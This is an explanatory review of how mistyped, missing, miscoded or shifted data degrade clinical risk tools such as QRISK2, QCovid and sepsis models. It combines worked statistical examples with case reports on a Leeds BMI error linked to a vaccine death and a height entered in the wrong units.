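# Data quality failures in clinical prediction tools after deployment: the evidence and the monitoring proposed

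## What clinical risk tools are and where their data come from

Doctors use software to estimate a patient's risk of illness. Some of these tools have performed worse in daily care than in testing because the data they received were mistyped, missing, filed under the wrong person or unlike the data their developers had used.

A clinical risk tool is software that turns a patient's data into a risk estimate or category for use in care. Some tools only apply a rule. The coroner's report *Alexander Reid* (Longstaff, 2024) describes how the English health service searched family doctors' records in 2021 for vulnerable people to invite early for Covid-19 vaccination, and how a high enough body mass index could put a person on the list. Other tools apply a published formula, such as QRISK2, which gives the probability that a person will develop heart disease or have a stroke within ten years. Others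 are machine-learning models, such as the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Each of these tools takes its data from the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or practice keeps its patients' notes, codes, measurements and prescriptions. Under the English guideline, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), practices first estimate risk from data already in the record, then prioritise people with an estimated risk of 10% or more for a full assessment. (The guideline now specifies QRISK3 but allows its predecessor, QRISK2, where practice software still has it built in.) A person whose record understates their risk may therefore wait a long time for the assessment at which somebody would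 have noticed the error.

### The path of one blood pressure reading

Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading, is an input to QRISK2 and one of the vital signs that hospital staff record day and night. The reading passes through eight steps between the patient's arm and the alert, and an error can enter at any of them.

The first is measurement. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* covers 11 clinics where nursing assistants read blood pressure by hand until 2012. The clinics had trained them to read to an even digit, so about 20% of systolic readings should have ended in 0, but 32.8% did. Automatic devices, which can record any final digit, brought the share down to 12.4%, close to the expected 10%. Even then, the clinics recorded exactly 138, just under the 140 that doctors commonly treat as high, more often than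 chance would predict.

*The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes how nurses and healthcare assistants in four Oxford hospitals copied blood pressure figures from the measuring machine into a tablet on the same trolley, which sent them to the EHR. No software checked that the typed figure matched the measured one. Of the five million sets of vital signs that staff entered between 2016 and mid-2019, 7.9% lacked one or both blood pressure figures. The researchers estimate that staff rounded 2.2% of systolic readings to the nearest 10 and, more seriously, entered 36.0 °C in place of the true temperature in 11.3% of cases. The thermometers show an error when they fail, not a default value, so the researchers suspect that staff skipped the measurement and typed a plausible number. Staff entered 36.0 °C more often for older patients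 and after a previous normal set of readings, so these errors are not random.

Miscopying is harder to count, because someone has to compare the record with the device. In one intensive care unit, *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors* reports miscopying in 2% of blood glucose entries in the paper log and 8% in the electronic chart. Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, compared charted readings for 27 ventilated children with a system that stored the bedside monitor's output automatically. The median difference in cuff systolic pressure was 8.3 mm Hg and the largest was 21 mm Hg. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in blood pressure, since the paired readings could be up to a minute apart.

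Typing in readings also delays them. For *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, Skyttberg, Chen and Koch (2018) watched staff take 200 vital signs in a Stockholm emergency department. Readings entered by hand took 7.7 minutes on average to reach the EHR, compared with 0.6 minutes through an automatic link, and 10 of the 200 never arrived, compared with 4 through the link. A tool that runs before the new reading arrives uses the previous one. The Oxford staff could scan the patient's wristband to find the right record, but if someone skips the scan or has the wrong chart open, a correct reading can be recorded for the wrong patient.

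A clinical code is a standard label for a diagnosis, test or treatment, such as an ICD-10 code (ICD is the International Classification of Diseases). QRISK2 takes account of treated high blood pressure as well as the blood pressure reading, but only if the patient's record contains a coded diagnosis and at least one prescription. If the doctor writes "BP still high" in free text and never enters the code, the formula treats the patient as not having the condition. Code systems also change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by over 20%, though the population's health had hardly changed.

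Readings can be duplicated or lost in storage. Nurses in the Stockholm study who used the automatic link reported double entries and lost values when the connection failed, and some kept paper notes for safety. An error can also stay in the record after the software it was entered in has been replaced. The figure that triggered the vaccination rule in Longstaff's case dated from 2004, and TPP (2024), which supplies the practice's current records system, said that staff had entered it in an earlier system.

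Extraction is the query that fetches the reading for the tool. It has to choose one from many, usually the latest, which may be years old. Researchers who extract the same data for a study tend to clean them first. *Examining the effectiveness of telemonitoring with routinely acquired blood pressure data* excluded systolic values under 60 or over 262 and any reading whose diastolic value exceeded the systolic. A live tool has no such checks unless someone builds them in, and even these would accept a 120 mistyped as 210.

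Code mapping is the table that specifies which codes in the record count as which input of the tool. For QRISK, "rheumatoid arthritis" includes Felty's syndrome, Caplan's syndrome and adult-onset Still's disease. If a code is wrongly left off the table, the tool misses the condition in every patient who has only that code. If a code is wrongly included, the tool attributes the condition to people who don't have it. Outsiders may be unable to check the table. *The importance of blood pressure thresholds versus predicted cardiovascular risk* acknowledges that its version of the QRISK2 inputs could not be confirmed because the code lists were unpublished.

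The tool then calculates the score. If an input is missing, the tool may use a substitute called a default value. *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* used the online QRISK2 calculator and left a field blank when a test result was absent or more than a year old. The calculator filled the blank with a value predicted from the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. That is a reasonable guess for the average person, but the study's patients had schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, and NICE warns that QRISK2 may understate risk in this group.

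In the last step, the tool flags a patient or advises treatment if the score is above the alert threshold. If the threshold is 10%, patients scored at 9.8% and 10.2% are medically alike, but only the second is flagged. A small error in a reading can therefore change whether a patient is flagged when the score is near the threshold, but it rarely matters when the score is far from it.

### Measuring how well a tool predicts

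Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the usual measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Their test data cover 894 women. At an alert threshold of 10%, above which the surgeon would choose the more extensive operation, the results were these:

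| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578 (72%). This value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 5% of the women had had cancer, and the detection and false alarm rates had been the same, about one in eight flagged women would have had it.

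Two other measures use the scores themselves. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well a tool ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a random patient who has the event gets a higher score than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For ADNEX it was 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. The simplest check is the O/E ratio, which is observed events divided by predicted events. A ratio above 1 means the tool understates risk. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, because the predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers and there were 434.

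A model can discriminate well and still be very badly calibrated. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, an example from Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold. A data fault that lowers everyone's score by a similar amount has the same effect on a smaller scale, so a good AUROC is poor evidence that the data feed is intact.

### Kinds of validation

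Validating a tool means comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. The easiest way is to test it on the same patients used to build it, but this makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, drew repeated samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and built a model on each. In the small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the whole dataset. Internal validation corrects for this optimism by testing on patients from the same population, for example by building the model on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating until each tenth has been used for testing.

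External validation tests a tool on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use, and performance usually drops. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external validation. Bad data need not be the reason for such a drop, as about a third of this one occurred because the test patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. They also cite a model of death from Covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts. Its average ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.65, and the likely range for a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89, or from overstating deaths fourfold to understating them by nearly half. A good result at one external site is therefore weak evidence that a tool will perform well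 at another hospital.

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, used 981 general practices to develop the QRISK3 formula and another 328 to validate it. The validation patients were new, but all the practices used the same supplier's records software, EMIS, and came from the same research database. This kind of test checks the formula but not the extraction and code mapping that another supplier has to write to run that formula in a surgery.

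Most validation is retrospective, meaning that researchers apply the tool to existing records. Prospective testing collects data as care happens. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that prospective testing makes it easier to get good data but takes more time and money. They also say that test inputs must match what is available at the moment of use, so a tool meant for use before an operation must not be given anything recorded during or after it. This is easy to get wrong with finished records. The Stockholm readings, for example, were filed under the time of measurement, so they would appear to have been available from that time. One way to avoid the problem is silent deployment, in which a hospital runs the tool on live data without showing its output to clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to consider this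 when they take a tool into a new setting.

### Three families of failure

A value in a patient's record can be wrong because of a typing error, a skipped measurement, a wrong unit or a default that does not fit.

Records can be duplicated or wrongly joined even when each item in them is accurate. One person may have two records with half their history in each, two people may share one record, or a single event may appear twice. Developers face the same problem when they link databases. The QRISK3 team linked practice, hospital and death records by NHS number, which was valid and complete for 99.8% of practice patients and 98% of hospital records. If a link fails, a heart attack recorded in hospital can go uncounted.

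Development and deployment data can differ even when every entry is correct, a problem called dataset shift. The meaning of an input may change, as with newer troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart attacks but which also turn positive in many other conditions. The timing of tests may differ. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result, so a change in ward routine can alter the scores of patients whose health is unchanged. Patterns of missing data may also differ. In the QRISK3 development data, 82.8% of women and 68.3% of men had a recorded systolic pressure, and only about a quarter of patients had complete figures for pressure, weight, cholesterol and smoking. The developers filled the gaps statistically, so a calculator that fills them another way is no longer quite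 the tool they tested. The population may differ too, as when a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes fell from an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one.

Temporal shift comes from changes over time in patients, care or recording. Infrastructure shift comes from extracting the same facts through a research database in one case and a live feed in the other.

The families overlap, which can cause problems when data quality improves. Suppose developers built a sepsis model on records full of false 36.0 °C temperatures. If a hospital starts measuring temperature properly, the true values will relate to sepsis differently from the values the model was fitted to. Van Calster and colleagues point out more generally in their 2023 paper that better measurements at validation can make a tool perform worse. Cleaning the data helps reliably only if the development data were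 clean in the same way.

### Why these failures are often silent

Ordinary software usually stops when it receives a letter where it expects a number. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs. The same is true of formulas and rules. A risk tool will accept a systolic pressure of 110 even if the patient's real pressure is 170. It replaces a blank with a default value and treats a missing code as "no". The output is still a percentage in the usual range, and the clinician may see only that.

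A single patient's outcome also cannot show whether the score was accurate. As Riley and colleagues point out, nobody can observe an individual's probability of an event, only whether it happened. A woman with a score of 4% who has a heart attack may have been unlucky, or may have had a true risk of 15%. Such errors can be detected only in groups of patients, and for QRISK2 the outcomes take ten years to collect.

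If a tool's alerts lead to effective treatment, some predicted events never happen and the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) falls. Missing inputs that make the tool underestimate risk raise the ratio. If both happen, the ratio could be close to 1, and a practice could wrongly conclude that its data were sound.

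## What a wrong input does to a risk score: theory and a worked example

Many clinical risk tools are logistic regression models. With a single input x, such a model gives

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

where a fixes the risk of a patient whose x is 0, and b fixes how steeply risk rises with x. The sum a + bx is the logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the record gives an x that is wrong by an amount d, the log-odds move by b × d and the odds change by a factor of exp(b × d). A real tool has many inputs, but as long as it simply adds them up, this factor is the same for every patient.

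Suppose x is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and b is 1.5. If the diagnosis never reaches the tool, the odds come out 4.5 times too low. The effect on the risk depends on where the patient started:

| Correct risk | Score with diabetes missing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 18% | 4.7% |
| 33% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 67% |

At low risks the score falls to about a quarter of the correct value. At high risks the proportional drop is smaller, but the drop in percentage points can be larger. If the tool advises treatment at 10%, the missing code changes the advice for every patient with diabetes whose correct risk is between 10% and 33%.

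### A mapping fault in 10,000 patients

In this example, the tool's only input is diabetes, with a = −3 and b = 1.5. It predicts a risk of 4.7% for patients without diabetes and 18.2% for patients with it. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have diabetes. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the tool flags only those 1,000. If the model is right, 182 of them and 427 of the other 9,000 will have the event, for a total of 609.

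Now suppose the code mapping omits some diabetes codes, and 500 of the 1,000 patients have their diabetes recorded only under those codes. The tool gives these 500 a risk of 4.7%, about a quarter of the true figure, and does not flag them. About 91 of them will have the event. Treatment rarely prevents every event, so the fault would account for only some of these, about 23 if treatment would have prevented a quarter of them.

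Leaving treatment effects aside, the usual performance measures change like this:

| | Correct data | Half of diabetes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 500 |
| Events predicted | 609 | 542 |
| Events observed | 609 | 609 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.55 |

With a yes-or-no input, AUROC equals (1 + sensitivity − false alarm rate) / 2. With correct data, the tool flags 29.9% of patients who have the event and 8.7% of those who do not, so AUROC is (1 + 0.299 − 0.087) / 2 = 0.606. The fault halves both rates, which lowers AUROC to 0.553.

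The overall O/E ratio rises only to 1.12 because the 500 patients are just 5% of the total. Among those 500, the ratio is 3.8. The overall ratio is closer to 1 than the 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and is hard to distinguish from chance in a small group. In 1,000 patients, the faulty tool would predict 54 events and about 61 would occur, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by seven in either direction.

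Positive predictive value does not change. A doctor who reviewed the flagged patients would find that they all had diabetes and that 18% went on to have the event, as predicted. All the harm is to patients whom nobody reviews. A basic input check that counts coded diagnoses would show the fault at once, because the share of patients with a diabetes code would drop from 10% to 5%.

### The same fault in the development data

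The outcome is different if the faulty mapping was already in place when the developers built the model. Their data would then record 500 patients as having diabetes, with an event rate of 18.2%, and 9,500 as not having it, with an event rate of 5.5%. Fitting the model to these records gives a = −2.85 and b = 1.35. Validation would give an AUROC of 0.55 and an O/E ratio of 1, and so would any check after deployment, as long as the mapping stayed the same.

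The tool still performs exactly as its developers reported, but the error harms the 500 patients, who get a score of 5.5% and no treatment.

If the hospital then corrects the mapping without refitting the model, the tool flags all 1,000 patients with diabetes and AUROC rises to 0.61. But it still predicts a 5.5% risk for the other 9,000, whose actual risk is 4.7%, so the O/E ratio drops to about 0.9. The correction is worth making because the right patients now get treatment, but a hospital that monitored only calibration would conclude that the tool had got worse.

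For the same reason, *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide for developers, warns that correcting every error by hand may not help if the live system cannot repeat the corrections.

### Random, systematic and differential error

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, set out the general theory. They relate a rough measurement W to a more exact one, X:

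W = ψ + θX + ε

Here ψ is a constant shift, θ stretches or shrinks the values, and ε is random noise that averages zero.

Random error is noise alone, such as the small differences between repeated readings on the same scale. Error is systematic when ψ is not 0 or θ is not 1. A hospital that switches to a brand of blood glucose monitor with a different calibration adds a constant to every reading, so ψ is not 0. People who report their own weight may understate it more the heavier they are, which makes θ less than 1. The hidden diabetes codes are also systematic error, because the recorded value is on average half the true value.

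Differential error is error that differs between patients who have the event and patients who do not. Using the tool can itself cause it. For example, doctors who know that weight affects the score may weigh the patients they are worried about and only ask the others what they weigh.

These errors affect AUROC in different ways. If an input follows a bell curve both in patients who have the event and in those who do not, then approximately

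AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where m₁ and m₀ are the two groups' averages, s₁² and s₀² are their variances, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With averages 1 apart and both variances equal to 1, AUROC is 0.76. Noise with a variance of 1 in every reading lowers it to 0.69. Adding 10 to every reading does nothing, because the two averages move together.

In *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) derived an expression of this kind and applied it to D-dimer, a blood test used in patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Noisier measurement lowered the expected AUROC, while a constant error left it unchanged if the error was the same in patients with and without the disease. As differences between settings became more complicated, they found the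 direction of the change harder to predict, and AUROC could rise.

A constant error does change the predicted risks, however. In one set of the 2019 simulations, Luijken and colleagues raised every input by a quarter of its standard deviation at validation. AUROC stayed at 0.700, but the predicted odds were about 17% too high.

### Simulating a change in measurement

The main simulations by Luijken and colleagues covered 432 scenarios. In each, they generated a development sample of 2,000 patients and a validation sample of 2,000, about half of whom had the event, and repeated the validation 10,000 times. They varied the amount of noise, the constant shift and the stretch, so that some models met better measurements at validation than in development and others met worse ones. They call such a difference measurement heterogeneity. For a model with one input and random error only, the average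 results were these:

| Noise at validation | AUROC in development | AUROC at validation | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than in development | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Same as in development | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Less than in development | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

The calibration slope measures whether predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. It is the number by which the model's log-odds must be multiplied to match the observed outcomes, and 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.38, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% had an actual risk of about 70%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 30%. With a slope of 3.11, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% had an actual risk of about 78%.

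In the middle row, the measurements are as noisy at validation as in development, and calibration is perfect. Exact measurements would rank patients better, but the development results already reflect the weaker ranking. In the last row, measurements are more accurate at validation than in development, which improves the ranking but badly damages calibration. Trial data, which researchers usually collect with care, can therefore be a poor basis for a tool that will run on ordinary records.

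Adding systematic error improved or worsened performance, depending on the error's direction. When the noise was greater at validation and θ was 0.5, AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.590 and the slope was 0.25. When the noise was unchanged and θ was 0.5, the closest match to the hidden diabetes codes, AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.635.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the faulty input was the model's only input. Models with two inputs were less affected when one of them was measured consistently. Most clinical tools have more than two inputs, so a fault in one will usually have a smaller effect on the overall statistics, though not necessarily on the patients whose data are wrong.

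### Changing the measurement in real patients

In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* (2020), Luijken, Wynants and colleagues repeated the exercise with clinical data. In nine cases where doctors could measure an input in two ways, they built a model with one version and tested it with the other, then swapped the two. They built and tested the models on the same patients, so differences between populations could not explain the results. The table shows six of these measurement changes. The calibration intercept is 0 if the predicted risks are right on average, positive if the tool understates them and negative if it overstates them.

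| Change at validation | Patients | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tumour diameter instead of the largest | 5,914 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 50 mm cap on the size of the tumour's solid part left out | 5,914 | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.009 |
| Grandparents, aunts and other second-degree relatives with bowel cancer not counted | 19,866 | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.007 |
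| Second-degree relatives with womb cancer not counted | 19,866 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.001 |
| Pregnancy hormone measured in urine instead of blood | 75 | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.080 |
| Pregnancy hormone measured with another laboratory kit | 75 | 0.05 | 1.01 | +0.013 |

The uncounted relatives are the closest parallel to the diabetes example, because in both, part of an input is missing and the tool treats it as absent. The model estimates the chance that a patient with bowel cancer carries a mutation for Lynch syndrome, an inherited cause of that cancer. An intercept of 0.41 means the true odds were 1.5 times the predicted odds, so a patient scored at 10% had a risk of about 14%. The AUROC hardly changed from its initial 0.78.

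The missing cap is a programming error. The original formula treats any solid part larger than 50 mm as 50 mm, and whoever installs the model can leave out that step. Risks then come out too high and too extreme, again with almost no change in AUROC. This fits Van Calster and colleagues' view that differences in measurement particularly damage calibration.

The hormone example showed the largest effects but had only 75 patients. The interval for its slope of 0.50 runs from 0.22 to 0.91, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Several of the other changes made no practical difference. Calibration worsened more when the input was strongly related to the outcome or when the two ways of measuring it agreed poorly. Each of the nine examples changed a single input, and the researchers expect a larger combined effect on AUROC when several inputs change together.

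Hospitals may be able to estimate before launch how much differences in measurement will harm a tool's predictions. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose a way to do this in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. Their analysis is for tools whose inputs clinicians will measure differently in practice from how researchers measured them in both development and validation. Their example is the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes, with body mass index as the input measured differently.

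Wrong inputs do not always show up in performance measures. In *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases*, van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2017) studied 2,363 Dutch patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They calculated CHA2DS2-VASc, a points score for stroke risk, once from the family doctors' diagnosis codes and again after reading each patient's whole file. The codes recorded heart failure in 28.1% of patients, compared with 18.3% in the checked files, and vascular disease in 34.6%, compared with 26%. Yet AUROC for predicting death was 0.685 with the codes and 0.682 with the checked data, and the calibration slope was 1.00 with both.

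The researchers suggest that some errors cancel out because the score uses simple weights of one or two points per item. Age and sex also came from municipal registers and had almost no error, and age probably accounts for much of the risk of death. The researchers used death as the outcome because it is easy to establish, but the score is meant to predict stroke, and the result might not hold for strokes. Many individual scores were still wrong, and the median score was 4 points from the codes and 3 from the files.

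### Removing values on purpose

The same logic applies to missing inputs, because a rule for filling gaps is in effect part of the measurement. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios in which 10%, 20% or 50% of patients lacked one of two inputs. Each scenario had 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. They compared several ways of filling the gaps, such as inserting the average or using multiple imputation, which draws several plausible values for each gap and combines the results.

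They found that if a tool will accept missing inputs in use, its developers should fill the gaps in the same way at every stage. Models built with any other method lost calibration when averages were used to fill the gaps in practice, whatever the reason for the gaps. Validation with multiple imputation also gave a wrong estimate of how a tool would perform with averages, because that method estimates performance as if nothing were missing.

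The team's real example of this mismatch is QRISK, which was developed with multiple imputation but in use replaces missing values with averages or the most common category. They argue that, in principle, a tool like this needs two models, one for patients with complete data and one for everyone else. A second test, on 6,600 lung operations with 204 deaths within 90 days, also found sizeable errors when the methods for filling in missing values did not match. The work covers only regression models, and the lung registry had already dropped any variable with more than 20% of values missing, which may have made the differences look smaller.

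Some models use missing data as information, since doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, cautions that this approach assumes the reasons for missing data will stay the same.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) tested this by deleting measurements. Its models predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One version used the measured values and their trends, and another also used how often and when staff took the measurements. In models trained at one hospital, adding frequency and timing raised AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 in later patients there. It gave no clear benefit in 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, where AUROC was 0.818 with the added information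 and 0.819 without it.

Pike then trained models on the multi-hospital data and removed measurements at random from the test records. The comparison used log loss, which rises when a model gives a low probability to what happened. With complete records, the version that used measurement patterns was better by 0.004. With half the measurements gone, the advantage almost disappeared, and with three quarters gone, that version was worse by 0.005. Removing the final 12 hours made it worse by 0.018. For scale, total log loss in the transfer to other hospitals was about 0.29. Retraining on records thinned in the same way restored the advantage, but the retrained models did worse on complete records.

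The retraining result follows the same pattern as the diabetes example. The machine learning model's loss came largely from the mismatch between training and use, rather than from the missing data itself. But the deletions were artificial, and staff do not skip measurements at random. Pike acknowledges that real changes in monitoring may have different effects.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that answer questions by searching a database of patient records. Corrupting the records, individual values or the questions themselves reduced average success from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% on corrupted ones. The agents could return plausible answers that the records did not support. They are not risk scores, so these figures cannot be applied to a tool like QRISK, but in both cases errors can go unnoticed.

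Theory cannot show how often such errors happen, because researchers chose the error in nearly all these experiments. Tsvetanova's team decided how many values to remove, Pike decided how many to delete, and the fault that hid half the diabetes codes was equally arbitrary. Checks of real records give some idea of how common coding errors are. Besides the Dutch heart failure figures, a chart review for *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* found that diagnosis codes were about 80% accurate. But standing error rates do not measure how often a tool in use meets errors that its development data did not contain. That evidence has to come from faults found in use, such as those in QRISK2 and in QCovid, a formula for the risk of severe Covid-19.

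## Case reports: mistyped values and records attached to the wrong person

In February 2004 a clinician at a surgery in Leeds entered an 11-year-old boy's height as 145 cm and his weight as 145 kg, probably by typing the height twice. The height was ordinary for his age, but the weight gave him a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 68.97. His BMI at nine had been 14.88, which at 145 cm would mean a weight of about 31 kg.

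Alexander Reid was 28 when the English Covid-19 vaccination programme invited him ahead of other people his age. BBC News' *AstraZeneca Covid vaccine death linked to GP surgery error* gives his family's account of what followed. Reid rang his GP surgery to ask why he had been chosen, and the person who answered did not know and told him to count himself lucky. He had his first dose of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on 21 March 2021. On 7 April officials advised that people under 30 should start with a different vaccine, but that anyone who had already had one AstraZeneca dose should have a second. Reid had his second dose on 18 May. He died on 29 June of a clot in the veins that drain the brain, caused by a rare immune reaction to the vaccine.

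The reaction is extremely rare, and BBC News cites an estimate that the vaccine saved millions of lives. Giving priority to very heavy people also made medical sense. HDR UK's *COVID-19 vaccine protects people of all body weights from hospitalisation and death* summarises a study of nine million adults in England, in which people with a very high BMI were more likely to become severely ill and vaccines greatly reduced severe illness at every body size. A wrong number placed Reid in this high-BMI group, although he did not share its risks.

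### What caused the invitation

Longstaff, the coroner who investigated the death, reasoned that if the clinician had not recorded the wrong BMI, or if the software had challenged it, the programme would not have classed Reid as vulnerable. Reid would then not have been offered a dose before the advice changed, and he would not have died when he did. He had his first dose only 17 days before the new advice, so even a short wait would have been enough.

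The argument depends on the wrong BMI having triggered the invitation, and NHS England (2024) doubts that it did. In February 2021 the health service ran the QCovid formula over patients' records to find people at high risk. It used only BMI values from the previous five years, reduced anything above 47 to 47, and assumed 31 where it had no usable value. A figure from 2004 would have been too old to count. NHS England therefore thinks it unlikely that the error put Reid on the national list, though local health bodies could make lists of their own and it cannot comment on those. (Its letter gives the BMI as 69.87, with two digits swapped.)

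The inquest's expert had instead blamed the specification that the programme used to monitor vaccination and recall patients. PRIMIS, a group at the University of Nottingham, wrote a national specification that fits this description. It contains over 17,000 clinical codes and rules that sort patients into priority groups. NHS England does not discuss it in its reply. Both accounts can be true, since the QCovid formula could have ignored the old BMI while the recall rules used it. The surgery's explanation also fits the expert's. According to Reid's mother, the surgery wrote in February 2023 that a raised BMI on its system could have triggered the invitation.

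The expert's account is more persuasive, but it is testimony about how the system worked, and nobody has published a trace of the rule that selected Reid. RCGP (2024), the professional college of family doctors, noted that there had been no root cause analysis, and that without one it could not estimate how much improving data entry would help.

### Where a check could have caught the error

The inquest heard that checking several items in each person's record was not feasible within the Covid-19 programme, and that it would be easier to build checks into the software where staff type the data. The RCGP agreed and listed the signs of error that a computer could have detected in 2004. A height of 145 cm is about the 65th centile for a boy of that age, while the 99.6th centile for weight is about 65 kg. The same number appeared in the height and weight fields. The weight and BMI had also risen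 since the previous reading by more than any child could grow.

Longstaff sent his report to the companies that supply records software to family doctors. EMIS (2024), whose older system the practice was using in 2004, described the prompts in its present product. Cegedim (2024), the supplier of Vision, distinguished between hard limits, which block an entry, and soft limits, which only warn. TPP's SystmOne is the system the practice moved to in 2019. The replies suggest that the same entry would fare like this today:

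| System | Checks the supplier describes | An 11-year-old recorded at 145 kg |
|---|---|---|
| SystmOne (TPP) | Weight up to 500 kg, calculated BMI up to 150 | Accepted |
| EMIS Web | Earlier values, a trend graph and healthy-weight guidance on screen, expected limits for height | No block on the weight, but the user sees the earlier values |
| Vision 3 (Cegedim) | Warning outside 0.5 to 180 kg, block above 1,000 kg, no BMI for children under 16 | Weight accepted without a warning, no BMI calculated |

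Vision 3 comes closest to preventing what happened, because it would not have recorded a BMI. But the record would still contain the weight of 145 kg, and a query that combined it with a later adult height of 180 cm would give a BMI of 45.

TPP argued that the software has to accept a BMI of 69 because a living person can have one. EMIS concluded that no further development was needed. Cegedim said that a check that takes age into account was possible, but that it had no plans to build one and the NHS did not require it. NHS England said there is currently no practicable way to check a BMI against other items in the record, because normal values vary with age and sex and perhaps with ethnicity. This seems to conflict with RCGP's list of clues. Cegedim's software already uses a patient's age to decide whether to calculate a BMI, although judging whether a weight is plausible is harder.

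TPP and RCGP also warned of alert fatigue, in which staff see so many warnings that they stop reading them. Warning staff about every unusual weight would add to this, but a warning shown only when a child's weight has quadrupled would appear very rarely.

Checks at entry do not catch errors already in the record, such as the 2004 figure that the practice brought with it to SystmOne. RCGP pointed out that a search of stored data could have found the figure during the some 16 years it was there, and that an extraction could ignore very old values, as the QCovid assessment did. So at least one simple check at the point of use was feasible during the pandemic.

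People could also have caught the error. TPP noted that practices had been asked to review the patients the programme flagged, and that the vaccinator probably could not see Reid's record. NHS England said the reason for including a patient on its list went back into the family doctor's record. But RCGP recalled that patients, surgeries and vaccination staff had complained that they could not see why someone was eligible, and that doctors had raised this with NHS England. NHS England now intends to show patients the reason in the NHS App. BMA (2024), the doctors' union, called the chain of events unique and thought a different outcome at any one step might have saved Reid. It also wanted patients to know why they are being offered a treatment.

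### Feet and inches in a centimetre field

A month before Reid's first dose, Liam Thorp, a 32-year-old journalist in Liverpool with no health conditions, also received an early vaccine invitation. Hancock (2021) reports in *Man offered vaccine after NHS error lists him as 6.2cm tall* that Thorp asked his surgery why. He is six foot two, but when he registered a year earlier, somebody had entered his height as 6.2 cm. This gave him a BMI of about 28,000 and put him in priority group six. The surgery corrected the record, and Thorp waited his turn.

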